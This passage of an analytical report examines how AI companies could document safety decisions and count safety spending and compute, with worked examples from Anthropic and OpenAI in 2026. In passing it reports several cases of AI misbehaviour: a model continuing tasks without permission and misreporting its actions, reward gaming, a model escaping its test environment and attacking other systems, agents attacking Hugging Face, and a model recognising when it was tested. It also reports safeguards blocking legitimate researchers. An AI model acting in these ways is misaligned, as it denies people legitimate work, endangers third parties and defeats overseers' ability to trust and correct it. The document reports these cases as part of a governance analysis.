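- **Dissent.** The head of sales wants to open the waiting list now. The head of infrastructure agrees to withhold Osprey, but only because of the chips.
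- **Conditions for reversal.** The testers will make 300 new attempts. If none succeeds, Ferrant will release Osprey within 30 days, through a waiting list if chips are still short.
- **Review.** 1 June.

The infrastructure team also keeps a separate log. On the first of each month, it sends the law firm the number of free chip-hours and an account of what the other chips are being used for. The people who build the safeguards have no part in this.

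Suppose free capacity reaches 900,000 chip-hours on 1 May but the safeguards don't pass until 10 July. Ferrant will have turned down about $9 million a month for more than two months, and a shortage of chips can't be the reason. Now suppose the safeguards pass on 10 May, while chips are still short. If Ferrant holds the model back until more chips arrive in August, it breaks its own 30-day rule, and the shortage is the obvious explanation. If it opens the waiting list by 9 June as promised, the shortage was evidently not enough to keep the model off the market.

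The waiting list matters most here because it commits Ferrant to a release even while chips are scarce. Outsiders can therefore tell the two reasons apart, which they couldn't do when Anthropic released Fable 5.

Ferrant could still cheat by working slowly on the safeguards until the chips arrived, so the record should also give the number of people working on them and the planned date of the test. Ferrant could also repeat the test until the safeguards passed by chance. If a safeguard lets through 1% of attacks, and the attacks are independent, its chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. That makes the test reasonably strict if Ferrant runs it once, but if Ferrant runs it every week, the same safeguard has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 weeks. The testers therefore have to report every run to the law firm, including the failures.

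### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

No AI company has published a record like Ferrant's for a major decision, but two accounts from 2026 come close enough to compare.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, describes two separate efforts that began in April. In the first, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Training environments are practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding, and a badly built one can reward it for cheating. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze they flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and put them back only after repairs. In the second effort, a security drive, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet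 "strict exit criteria" before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

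The table compares both with the eight parts of a good record. For OpenAI, the table relies on press accounts of what Jain said, so the company may have written down more than the table shows.

| Part of the record | Anthropic, spring 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and date | Month only, published over four months later | Confirmed 28 September, before an October launch |
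| Evidence of risk | Detailed, including Anthropic's own mistakes | Kinds of misbehaviour, but no scores |
| Alternatives rejected | None | None reported |
| Financial and competitive effects | Engineers moved and features paused, but no cost or delay to models | A missed launch, but no cost reported |
| Who gains | Missing | Not reported |
| Dissent | Missing | Not reported |
| Conditions for reversal | Repair and new certification for environments; unstated criteria for the engineers | A safety "bar" that the reports do not define |
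| Review date | None | None reported |

Anthropic openly describes failures in its post. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, and in February the company had thrown away three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its rewards. But the post's timing makes it weaker evidence of motive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, days after Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down. By the end of the month Anthropic had an obvious reason to show that it had been putting safety ahead of speed all along, and it presented the spring's work as a kind of pacing.

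That description may be fair, but the freeze applied to changes in the environments, which is different from a pause in training. Repairing broken tasks also makes training work better, and customers like reliable products, so Anthropic might have done much of this work without any worry about safety. A record from April of how long Anthropic expected the freeze to delay its next model would have helped to separate these reasons. The most striking evidence in the post makes the freeze look wise, but it came later and can't have been a reason for the decision. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic ran this experiment to help explain incidents it reported in July.

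OpenAI's decision was the more publicly damaging, because the company dropped a launch the day before its annual developer conference. It also had a commercial reason, since businesses don't want to pay for an agent that ignores their limits and then misreports what it did. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up some capability. How much business it gave up depends on how many customers would have tolerated the misbehaviour.

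The undefined bar is a bigger problem, because OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra despite serious doubts. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host, says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether that model was safe, partly because about half the time it recognised that it was in a test. Perhaps OpenAI requires each new model to do no worse than the last, which would explain both decisions. If so, it could publish that rule and the two scores.

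OpenAI has been more precise about training. *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, kept certain larger runs on hold while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one of them on 28 August. In a related account of its security controls, OpenAI said that many other jobs would stay paused until they met the new security standard, with safety work restarting first. Outsiders can at least ask whether a restarted job had met that standard.

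### Promises made in advance, and rewritten

In a safety framework, a company writes down in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. It makes these commitments before it knows what it will have to give up to keep them, but it can rewrite the framework once it finds out.

Anthropic did so in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay by a critic, notes that the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could no longer keep its models safe. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and grade itself against them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that pausing alone would not make the world safer.

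In the essay, the critic notes that Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it, but admits that this doesn't prove the money caused the change. The comparison is hardly evidence, because the valuation rose so steeply that anything Anthropic did in 2026 would have coincided with a high one. The critic's better point is that Kaplan's reasoning was sound, nobody had to lie, and the commitment still disappeared once it became a disadvantage. People who had relied on the promise would have lost it even though an investigator would have found no pretext.

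The new version makes reasons easier to check in some ways. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic now promises a report on the overall risk every three to six months, including reviews of past decisions. Anthropic also says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review, but it is vague about when that would happen.

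Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, included the lost commitment in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and pointed out that a critic could invent an ulterior motive for each. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but believes that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced the decision in several cases. If he is right, Amodei's list is weaker evidence than it looks, and only someone who has seen those considerations, which decision records would have listed, can say by how much.

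A company can also weaken a promise by changing a definition. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of Anthropic's thresholds for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be a good scientific case for the new wording, since a search engine helps attackers too. But it's hard not to suspect that the company changed the threshold because its models had reached it. When a company changes a threshold, it should publish how its current models score under both wordings, and keep applying the old wording to any model it has already tested.

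In 2025, OpenAI instead wrote an exception into its framework in advance. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Its reason is much like Kaplan's, that one company's restraint does little good if the danger already exists. OpenAI also said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Rodriguez replies that the companies set their own limits, evaluate their own models and can change the limits whenever they like, and that competition makes each of them unwilling to slow down first. She wants an independent body to set and enforce the limits.

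Publishing an exception in advance is more honest than dropping a promise later, and because OpenAI must announce when it uses the exception, outsiders have a date to investigate. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals' systems are high-risk and which safeguards are comparable. The clause also lets the least careful serious competitor determine how far everyone else's standards can fall.

### A yearly account against a charter

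Anthropic makes a much broader promise in its charter. It is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version instead promised humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Either wording would justify nearly anything an AI company might want to do.

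In October 2026 Anthropic published its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first of a planned yearly series. Its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the foreword that the company had made significant progress towards its charter but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". On the accompanying web page, *Public Benefit Report*, the company divides success into five "pillars": the technical problems of AI safety are solved, safe practice is universal and backed by law, democracy and global stability are stronger, prosperity expands, and everyone shares the benefits.

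The pillars make the charter more definite, and a reader can now complain that Anthropic has neglected one of them. But they describe the state of the world, and Amodei acknowledges that the company has limited control over that. They can also conflict. The third includes democracies holding the lead in AI and the fourth includes unprecedented economic growth, so Anthropic could count a faster model as progress on both even if the model made the first harder to achieve. Many of the benefits in the foreword, such as quicker reports on an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of 33,000 serious software flaws, are also good advertisements for Claude.

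The company does admit faults. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes its statement that safeguards still block many legitimate researchers, who may wait days or weeks for clearance. This matters to the people affected, but a company that markets itself as cautious can fairly comfortably admit to being too cautious.

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told a wire service that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly. The same story, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, cites experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A company could address Kreps's test in a yearly report by listing the decisions in which profit and the charter conflicted, citing the record for each and noting which side won, though the list would be hard to believe if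 the charter always won.

Anthropic has been more candid about mixed motives elsewhere. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the company's safety research, medical research and discounts for nonprofits as having "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". The same announcement set up a charitable fund with 5% of the company's shares, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. After three such rises, to about 3.4 times the baseline, the fund could hold 11%. That is generous, but it gives even a wholly unselfish director a reason to favour growth, and any record the board writes should list that reason under "who gains".

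### How records go wrong

A record written before a company announces a decision can still come too late to show why the company made it. In the census case, the Justice Department sent its letter before the announcement, but Wilbur Ross already wanted the citizenship question by the time the letter was written. Staff should therefore start the record when somebody first proposes the decision, and keep the drafts so that a later reader can see if the safety section first appeared in the fourth draft, after the financial case was complete.

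Vague triggers are harder to avoid, because the people who write them often don't know yet what a good test would be. They can ask whether a supporter and an opponent of the company would agree that it had met the condition. The two would probably agree about "no success in 300 attempts" but not about "robust safeguards". A precise test can still turn out to be wrong, for example if attackers find a method that none of the testers tried. The company should then be free to override the test, provided it writes a new record and keeps the old one.

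Selective publication can mislead even when every record is true. Suppose a company makes 20 major decisions in a year, and safety is the main reason for 5 of them. If it publishes only those 5 records, readers will think it always puts safety first. The company can prevent this by deciding beforehand which decisions need a record, such as every model release, every delay of more than a month and every sale of shares, and by publishing a numbered list of all the records' titles and hashes. Readers would then know that the company had withheld 15 records.

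The last obstacle is the company's own lawyers, because opponents in a lawsuit can usually demand internal documents, and a frank sentence about a known danger or about hurting a competitor could be very expensive. A record in which a laboratory discussed its rivals' timetables would help the chatbot subscribers who sued over the calls for a slowdown. Candour is particularly difficult around a share sale. When a columnist asked Anthropic about its stated purpose and its finances in October, the company declined to comment and cited the rules on what firms may say during a listing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

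Lawyers may therefore advise executives to write less, or to put the discussion into requests for legal advice, which American courts generally protect from disclosure. This is often sensible for the company, but it leaves outsiders with only the press release to explain the decision. Sealing the record until a later date reduces the commercial harm, but a court can still order the company to produce it. Yet a company without records has little evidence to offer when it needs to prove its good faith. For the school board in the *Mt. Healthy* case, a dated record of its other reasons would have been the obvious first piece of evidence.

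## Counting the money spent on safety

If a company says it exists to make AI safe, people will reasonably ask how much it spends on safety, usually as a percentage. The *safety share* is the fraction of a stated total of money, staff or compute that goes to safety work. A company can honestly calculate very different safety shares of its spending from the same accounts.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

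In September 2026 Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it had spent on safety research, and told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It also said that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* describes the missing figure as spending on "AI research", probably by mistake, since the passage is about safety.

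Anthropic published a full version with many more numbers on 26 October and amended it twice in early November. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports operating expenses of $34.5 billion from January to September, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists three main kinds of cost: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. It estimates that at least $5.9 billion of an $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of the year went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

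Safety is not one of the three kinds of cost. Neither Tom's Hardware nor The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), which covers important numbers still missing after the first amendment, mentions a safety figure. Neither focuses on safety spending, so a figure could still be somewhere in the very long document. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for developing AI for the benefit of humanity, in 318 pages.

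The National Law Review did discuss some missing numbers, including third-quarter revenue and a table of contractual obligations, which Anthropic left blank in October and filled in on 2 November. Investors noticed these gaps because the document had a space for each number. The document doesn't need a space for safety spending, so nobody sees a blank when that figure is missing.

### Why ordinary accounts have no line for safety

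American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose. The salary of a researcher who tests whether a model deceives its users goes into the same line as the salary of one who teaches it to write better code. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, a new rule will require public companies to break down their main expenses into items such as employees' pay and depreciation, but they still won't have to report what the spending was for.

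Companies must also give separate figures for their business segments. But a segment is generally a part of the business that can earn revenue, so a safety research team, which has nothing to sell, probably wouldn't count as one.

These rules make sense for helping investors compare companies. An auditor can check that a company rented chips and, with more effort, find out which team used them. The auditor would have a much harder time checking what the team hoped to achieve. So the lack of a line for safety spending is no sign that Anthropic is hiding anything, and any other American AI company could leave it out too.

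Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as the company's state of incorporation. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, with facts measured against standards that the board has chosen. The board could choose safety spending as one of those standards, but it could also choose a measure that makes the company look better.

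A company can voluntarily publish a figure for its safety spending. It may hesitate because competitors would learn something about its plans, because the number might look small, or because investors could sue if it is misleading.

### What counts as safety

Before adding up its safety spending, the company has to decide which work counts as safety. A narrow definition might cover only research on keeping AI systems under human control and stopping people from using them to make weapons, while a wide one could also include privacy, fraud, biased answers and the effect of AI on jobs.

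A company's definition of safety can change its reported safety spending by billions of dollars. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying AI's effects on the economy and society. This research is useful, and people who worry about mass unemployment would call it safety. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's donation matching programme accounted for $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter alone. If Anthropic counted both as safety, its total would rise greatly, even though no more people would be studying whether Claude is safe.

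Safety spending has no single correct definition. A company can choose a wide one, as long as it publishes the list of included activities before the financial year begins and keeps to it.

### Splitting the dual-purpose work

Suppose a company has a research budget of $1,000 million. It spends $40 million on work that serves only safety, such as testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon. It spends $800 million on capability. The remaining $160 million is dual-purpose:

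- $100 million for training on human feedback
- $40 million for monitoring what AI agents do
- $20 million for finding inputs that make the models fail.

If none of the dual-purpose work counts as safety spending, the safety share is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. If half of it counts, the share is (40 + 80) ÷ 1,000, or 12%. If all of it counts, the share is 20%. If all of it is likewise counted as product spending, the product share is 96%.

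Counting half looks like a fair compromise, but it is only a convention. Nothing about training on human feedback makes it 50% safety.

The boundary between dual-purpose work and capability work can move too. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters analysis of the draft prospectus, describes Anthropic's view that AI has to become more powerful to become safer. Someone who believes this could call all $800 million of the capability work dual-purpose, and the safety share could then be anything from 4% to 100%.

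Publishing the three amounts, with a list of the larger projects in each, is therefore better than publishing a single percentage. Readers can then decide how to split the dual-purpose work and argue about whether a project is in the right group.

### Choosing the total

The share of spending that goes to safety also depends on which total the company divides by. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic spent $600 million on safety in the first half of 2026. That would be about 10% of Tom's Hardware's estimate for compute used in training, research and internal work, 6.7% of the whole compute bill, and 3.5% of operating expenses (about $17.0 billion, based on the revenue and operating loss that Rijo gives). A company that wants to report a high share will divide by research spending, while its critics will probably divide by total spending.

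The amount matters as well as the share, because these companies grow so fast. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's research and development costs rose about fivefold in a year. If safety spending had only tripled, a 10% share of those costs would have fallen to 6%. Readers would need both numbers, because the company would mention the increase in spending and its critics the smaller share.

Overheads such as offices, lawyers and recruiters cause less trouble if the company treats them consistently. Suppose the company in the example has $200 million of overheads and spreads them in proportion to its research costs. The safety-only work then costs $48 million out of $1,200 million, which is still 4%. If the company adds the $8 million of overheads to safety but leaves the total at $1,000 million, the safety share rises to 4.8%.

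Product compliance can distort the figure much more. Every software company has to block spam, recover stolen accounts and answer requests about personal data. If this work costs $60 million and the company adds it to safety but not to the total, the safety share rises from 4% to 10%. Safeguards are harder to categorize. The classifiers that check requests to Fable 5 exist for safety, but they run whenever a customer uses the model, so most of their cost belongs under serving customers, not research. The company should report the running cost of its safeguards separately.

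A company also has to put a price on the compute that its safety teams use. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts. Suppose a company uses 80 chip-hours at $1 each and 20 at $3 each, which comes to $140, and its safety teams use 10 of the 100 hours. At the average price, safety costs $14, or 10% of the bill. If the company decides that the safety teams used the expensive hours, safety costs $30, or 21%. At the cheap price it costs $10, or 7%. The teams do the same work in all three cases. The company should use the average price unless safety work caused it to rent the expensive chips.

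### New spending or a new label

A company can raise its safety share without spending any more money. If it moves a $50 million team from "model quality" to "safety" and the team keeps doing the same work, the share goes from 4% to 9%.

Real changes in safety spending can be hard to tell from relabelling. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Their work changed, so this wasn't just relabelling. But customers pay for reliability, and most of the moves were temporary, so counting all the engineers' salaries as new safety spending for the whole year would considerably overstate the increase.

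If a company changes what it counts as safety spending, it should recalculate earlier years under the new definition and also report the latest year under the old one. Companies already do this when they change how they report sales. If spending jumps under only one definition, the jump is due to how spending was defined.

### Counting only what would stop

The *avoidable-cost method* counts only the spending that would stop if the company dropped its safety aim, so the company does not have to split the cost of dual-purpose work by convention. In effect, the method applies the same-decision test to each project in the budget.

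In the example, suppose the company would cut only $10 million of the $100 million it spends on training with human feedback, the part that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. It would keep the rest because customers want correct and helpful answers. It would cut only $15 million of the $40 million for monitoring agents, since businesses also want agents that stay within their instructions, and $5 million of the $20 million for finding failures. Adding these $30 million in cuts to the $40 million of safety-only work gives $70 million, or 7%.

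The company may also have to do some of the safety-only work whatever its aims. If the law requires $10 million of the tests, excluding that amount lowers the share to 6%.

This is the best method for judging motive, but also the easiest to fudge, because it depends on what the company would have done in a situation that never arose. Managers can give whatever answer suits them. An outsider can look for evidence in old budget requests, or in what the company cut when money was short. Spending by similar firms that make no claims about safety would be a useful comparison, if they published it.

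The method can also be unfair to a company. If customers begin to demand safe agents, the avoidable cost of monitoring drops towards zero, even though the company monitors as much as before and protects the public just as well. Some of the most expensive safety decisions also involve no spending. A company that holds back a finished model for three months loses sales, but the loss doesn't appear in its research budget.

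### Rules that charities, borrowers and statisticians use

Other fields have had to sort money by purpose for decades. Their rules would all help with AI, though people have found ways around all of them.

Charities face a problem very like dual-purpose work. A cancer charity might send out a letter that explains how to check for a tumour and also asks for money. The charity would like to count the postage as health education, because donors prefer charities that spend little on fundraising. Under the American accounting rule ASC 958-720, it can charge part of the cost to its mission only if the letter passes three tests:

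- **Purpose.** The letter must ask readers to do something specific that helps the mission, apart from giving money. It fails if most of a fundraiser's fee depends on how much the letter brings in.
- **Audience.** The rule presumes a failure if the charity chose the recipients because they had given before or seemed likely to give. The charity can rebut this by showing that it also chose them because they could use the advice.
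- **Content.** The letter must actually support the mission, for instance by explaining how to do the check and why it matters.

If the letter fails any test, nearly all its cost counts as fundraising, even the part that would have counted as education in a separate letter.

For an AI company, the equivalent default would be to count dual-purpose work as capability. To count part of a project as safety spending, the company would have to show that the project had a written safety goal and that staff bonuses did not depend mainly on product scores. It would also need to show that people who work on safety use the results, and that the project includes a specific safety task, such as measuring how often a model hides its mistakes. In the example, training on human feedback might fail this test because the company rewards that team for pleasing users. If the other $60 million of dual-purpose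 work passed, and staff time sheets attributed $40 million of it to safety, the safety share would be 8%.

Charities still have some freedom in how they divide the cost of a letter that passes. *Management of Financial Information in Charitable Organizations* (Jones and Roberts, 2006) found signs that charities used this freedom to keep the reported share of spending on their mission steady from year to year. CharityWatch, an American charity rater, distrusts these divisions, so it moves much of the cost back to fundraising in its own calculations. An AI company's critics could do the same, but only if the company published the amounts it had divided, as the charity rule requires charities to do.

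The Green Bond Principles are voluntary rules for organisations that borrow money for environmental projects. They have four parts. The borrower describes what the money is for, explains how it will choose projects, tracks the money until it has spent it, and reports on the spending every year. The borrower can track the money by keeping it in a separate account or by following it through a formal internal process.

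Anthropic's share sale shows what tracking the proceeds would add. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company expected about $79.4 billion from the sale. It also quotes Dario Amodei promising further investment in safety research, but the quoted statement gives no amount. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases falling due in the year to September 2027, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Under rules like those for green bonds, Anthropic would have set aside a stated sum for named safety projects and reported each year how much was left.

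Tracking has a weakness because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic had already planned to spend $1 billion on safety, it could pay for that work from the tracked account and spend the $1 billion it saved on training bigger models. The risk is greatest for a company with plenty of cash, as Anthropic had even before the sale. The Green Bond Principles partly address this by recommending that borrowers estimate how much of the money will refinance existing projects. An AI company would need to say how much of its safety fund was for work it had already planned.

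Borrowers have also stretched the meaning of "green". In 2017 the Spanish oil company Repsol sold a €500 million green bond to make its refineries more efficient. More efficient refineries are better for the climate, but they are also more profitable and still make petrol. The Climate Bonds Initiative left the bond off its list of green bonds. A "safety bond" that paid for training on human feedback would raise a similar dispute, because that training can make a model both safer and more profitable.

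Statisticians use the OECD's *Frascati Manual* to measure research in a comparable way. One of its methods sorts government research budgets by main objective. A study of how a poison affects the body would count as defence if its purpose was to build a weapon, and as health if its purpose was to find an antidote. The manual also does not count routine testing as research, so it would exclude a standard check that an AI company runs before every release.

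Under a main-purpose rule, each project goes wholly into one group. In the example, human feedback would probably go to capability, while monitoring and finding failures would go to safety, so the safety share would be 10%. The rule is simple, but the classification of a borderline project can change the share a lot. If managers persuaded the statistician that the main purpose of human feedback was safety, the share would double to 20%.

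Companies have little reason to misreport their spending when governments only collect statistics on it, but a strong one when it earns them tax relief. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a policy that cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. The economists estimated that about 24% of the firms' reported research spending was relabelled expenses.

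Applied to the same $1,000 million budget, the methods give these results:

| Method | Counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only work | $40 million | 4% |
| Avoidable cost, before legal duties | $70 million | 7% |
| Charity tests | $80 million | 8% |
| Main purpose | $100 million | 10% |
| Half of dual-purpose work | $120 million | 12% |
| All dual-purpose work | $200 million | 20% |

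### Effort, motive and result

A well-defined safety share is good evidence of effort. It can expose a company that talks constantly about safety but spends almost nothing on it, which is the kind of safetywashing Scholl describes. It is much weaker evidence of why the company spends the money. In its draft prospectus, quoted by Business Today, Anthropic gives a commercial reason for building trustworthy systems, saying that "the market will reward it". A company that cared only about profit would also pay for safety research if it expected the research to prevent lawsuits, reassure nervous customers or attract recruits who wanted to work somewhere responsible.

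Changes in a company's safety spending can reveal more about its motives than the amount it spends. If a company cuts product research in a bad year but keeps its safety budget intact, that is evidence that it values safety, because it could have used the money elsewhere. Doubling the budget a month after a scandal is weaker evidence, because the company may simply want the scandal to end.

Spending also doesn't measure results. One team might find a reliable way to detect deception for $5 million while another spends $50 million and fails, yet the second would count ten times as much toward its company's safety share. Anthropic's admission that the returns are unclear is fair, because nobody yet knows how much a given amount of research improves safety.

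### The proposal to spend a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article with 25 authors, contains the best-known target for safety spending. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. It notes that only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were on safety.

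The proposal is easy to remember, and it would have companies spend money on safety before a disaster has shown where the money should have gone. If it applied to every company, each would also have less fear of losing to a rival that spends less. But the fraction is a judgement, and nobody has shown that a third would be enough or that a quarter would be too little.

A company with the example budget would struggle to reach the target honestly. If only safety-only work counted, spending would have to rise from $40 million to $333 million, and there may not be enough skilled researchers to use the money well. The company could reach the target much more cheaply by counting all its dual-purpose work, which brings the share to 20%, and then relabelling another $133 million of capability research as dual-purpose. A threshold encourages this relabelling, as the Chinese tax policy did. The term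 "ethical use" makes it even easier, because it could cover a lot of ordinary product work.

So far the proposal has had little visible effect. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a minimum for safety spending. Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large developers, reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one sample week in July 2026. That is far below a third, although the figure measures compute rather than money.

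A minimum for spending on safety-only work, with a published definition and an outside auditor, would be harder to game than a target of a third of all spending. The minimum could start below a third and rise as more researchers entered the field. It would also push companies towards work that the market doesn't already pay for, though they might neglect dual-purpose work that does more good.

Companies could make their own promises checkable without waiting for a law. Hindustan Times quotes Amodei as saying after the listing that Anthropic's talent would have to go towards checking that its systems are safe "even more so than it has already". That implies at least a rising share of staff time. Thezvi, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. If Anthropic published how many of them worked only on safety that month, and how many did dual-purpose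 work, anyone could check the promise a year later.

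## Counting the computing power spent on safety

Counting chip-hours avoids some of the accounting problems of counting money. An hour on a given chip is the same amount of work whether the company rented the chip under a cheap old contract or an expensive new one, and software can log who used it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for measuring its own compute, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But a company still has to say which chip-hours it means, and the best-known promise about safety compute left that unclear.

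### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then broke up the team. A few days later, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

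That summer Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. OpenAI told American senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover the whole company. The 2023 announcement gives this claim some support, because OpenAI said in it that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to what it was already doing to make products like ChatGPT safe. If OpenAI later counted that existing work, it could have come closer to 20% without giving Leike's team any more computing power.

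Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some of them may have been unhappy with OpenAI, but Leike's public complaint supports them. The team probably did get far less than its members expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because of four phrases in it:

- **"Secured"** could mean chips that were already running, or chips that OpenAI had ordered and not yet received. OpenAI did not publish the amount.
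- **"To date"** fixed the amount in July 2023, while the company's total compute went on growing.
- **"Over the next four years"** gave no schedule. OpenAI could have spread the compute evenly or left nearly all of it until the last year.
- **"Superintelligence alignment"**, the problem that the compute was for, came with no list of the projects that would count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its capacity then doubled every year. Its total over four years would be 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. If the promise meant a fifth of one year's work on the original chips, it would be 20 units, or 1.3% of the total. If it meant a fifth of those chips for all four years, it would be 80 units, or 5.3%. Many people probably heard a promise of 20% of everything, which would be 300 units. The words "to date"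 rule out that reading, but Altman's 2024 version omitted them, so he arguably made a much bigger promise about a much wider range of work.

The four years end in July 2027. Under the smallest reading, OpenAI could still use almost no computing power until the final year and then supply all 20 units in nine days. This would fit the wording, though it would be absurd because OpenAI has disbanded the team.

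OpenAI could have made the promise checkable by committing to use a minimum amount of compute, such as 5 million chip-hours, on a published list of projects in every quarter until July 2027, and to report each quarter's total within a month. It would also have needed a rule for compute that the researchers could not use. The head of the safety team should decide whether to hand it back, because otherwise an executive who wants the chips could decide that the team doesn't need them.

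*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant shares that Gan tried, the laboratory lost little by committing to one before knowing what the safety technology would be like, unless safety work also advanced capability. That exception is large, because so much safety work is dual-purpose. The model is a simple one of a complicated business, but it suggests that, outside that exception, not knowing years ahead how much compute safety research will need is a poor excuse for a vague pledge.

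In August 2026 OpenAI gave another figure of 20%, which is easy to confuse with its 2023 pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported it as the extra computing power used by the company's new monitoring. If a job takes 100 chip-hours and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, of the total. This is a real use of computing power for safety, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it. But the pledge was for research on how to control much stronger models, so monitoring today's models doesn't count toward it.

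### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic published a measurement of the share of its AI research compute that goes to safety in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, five days after Dario Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

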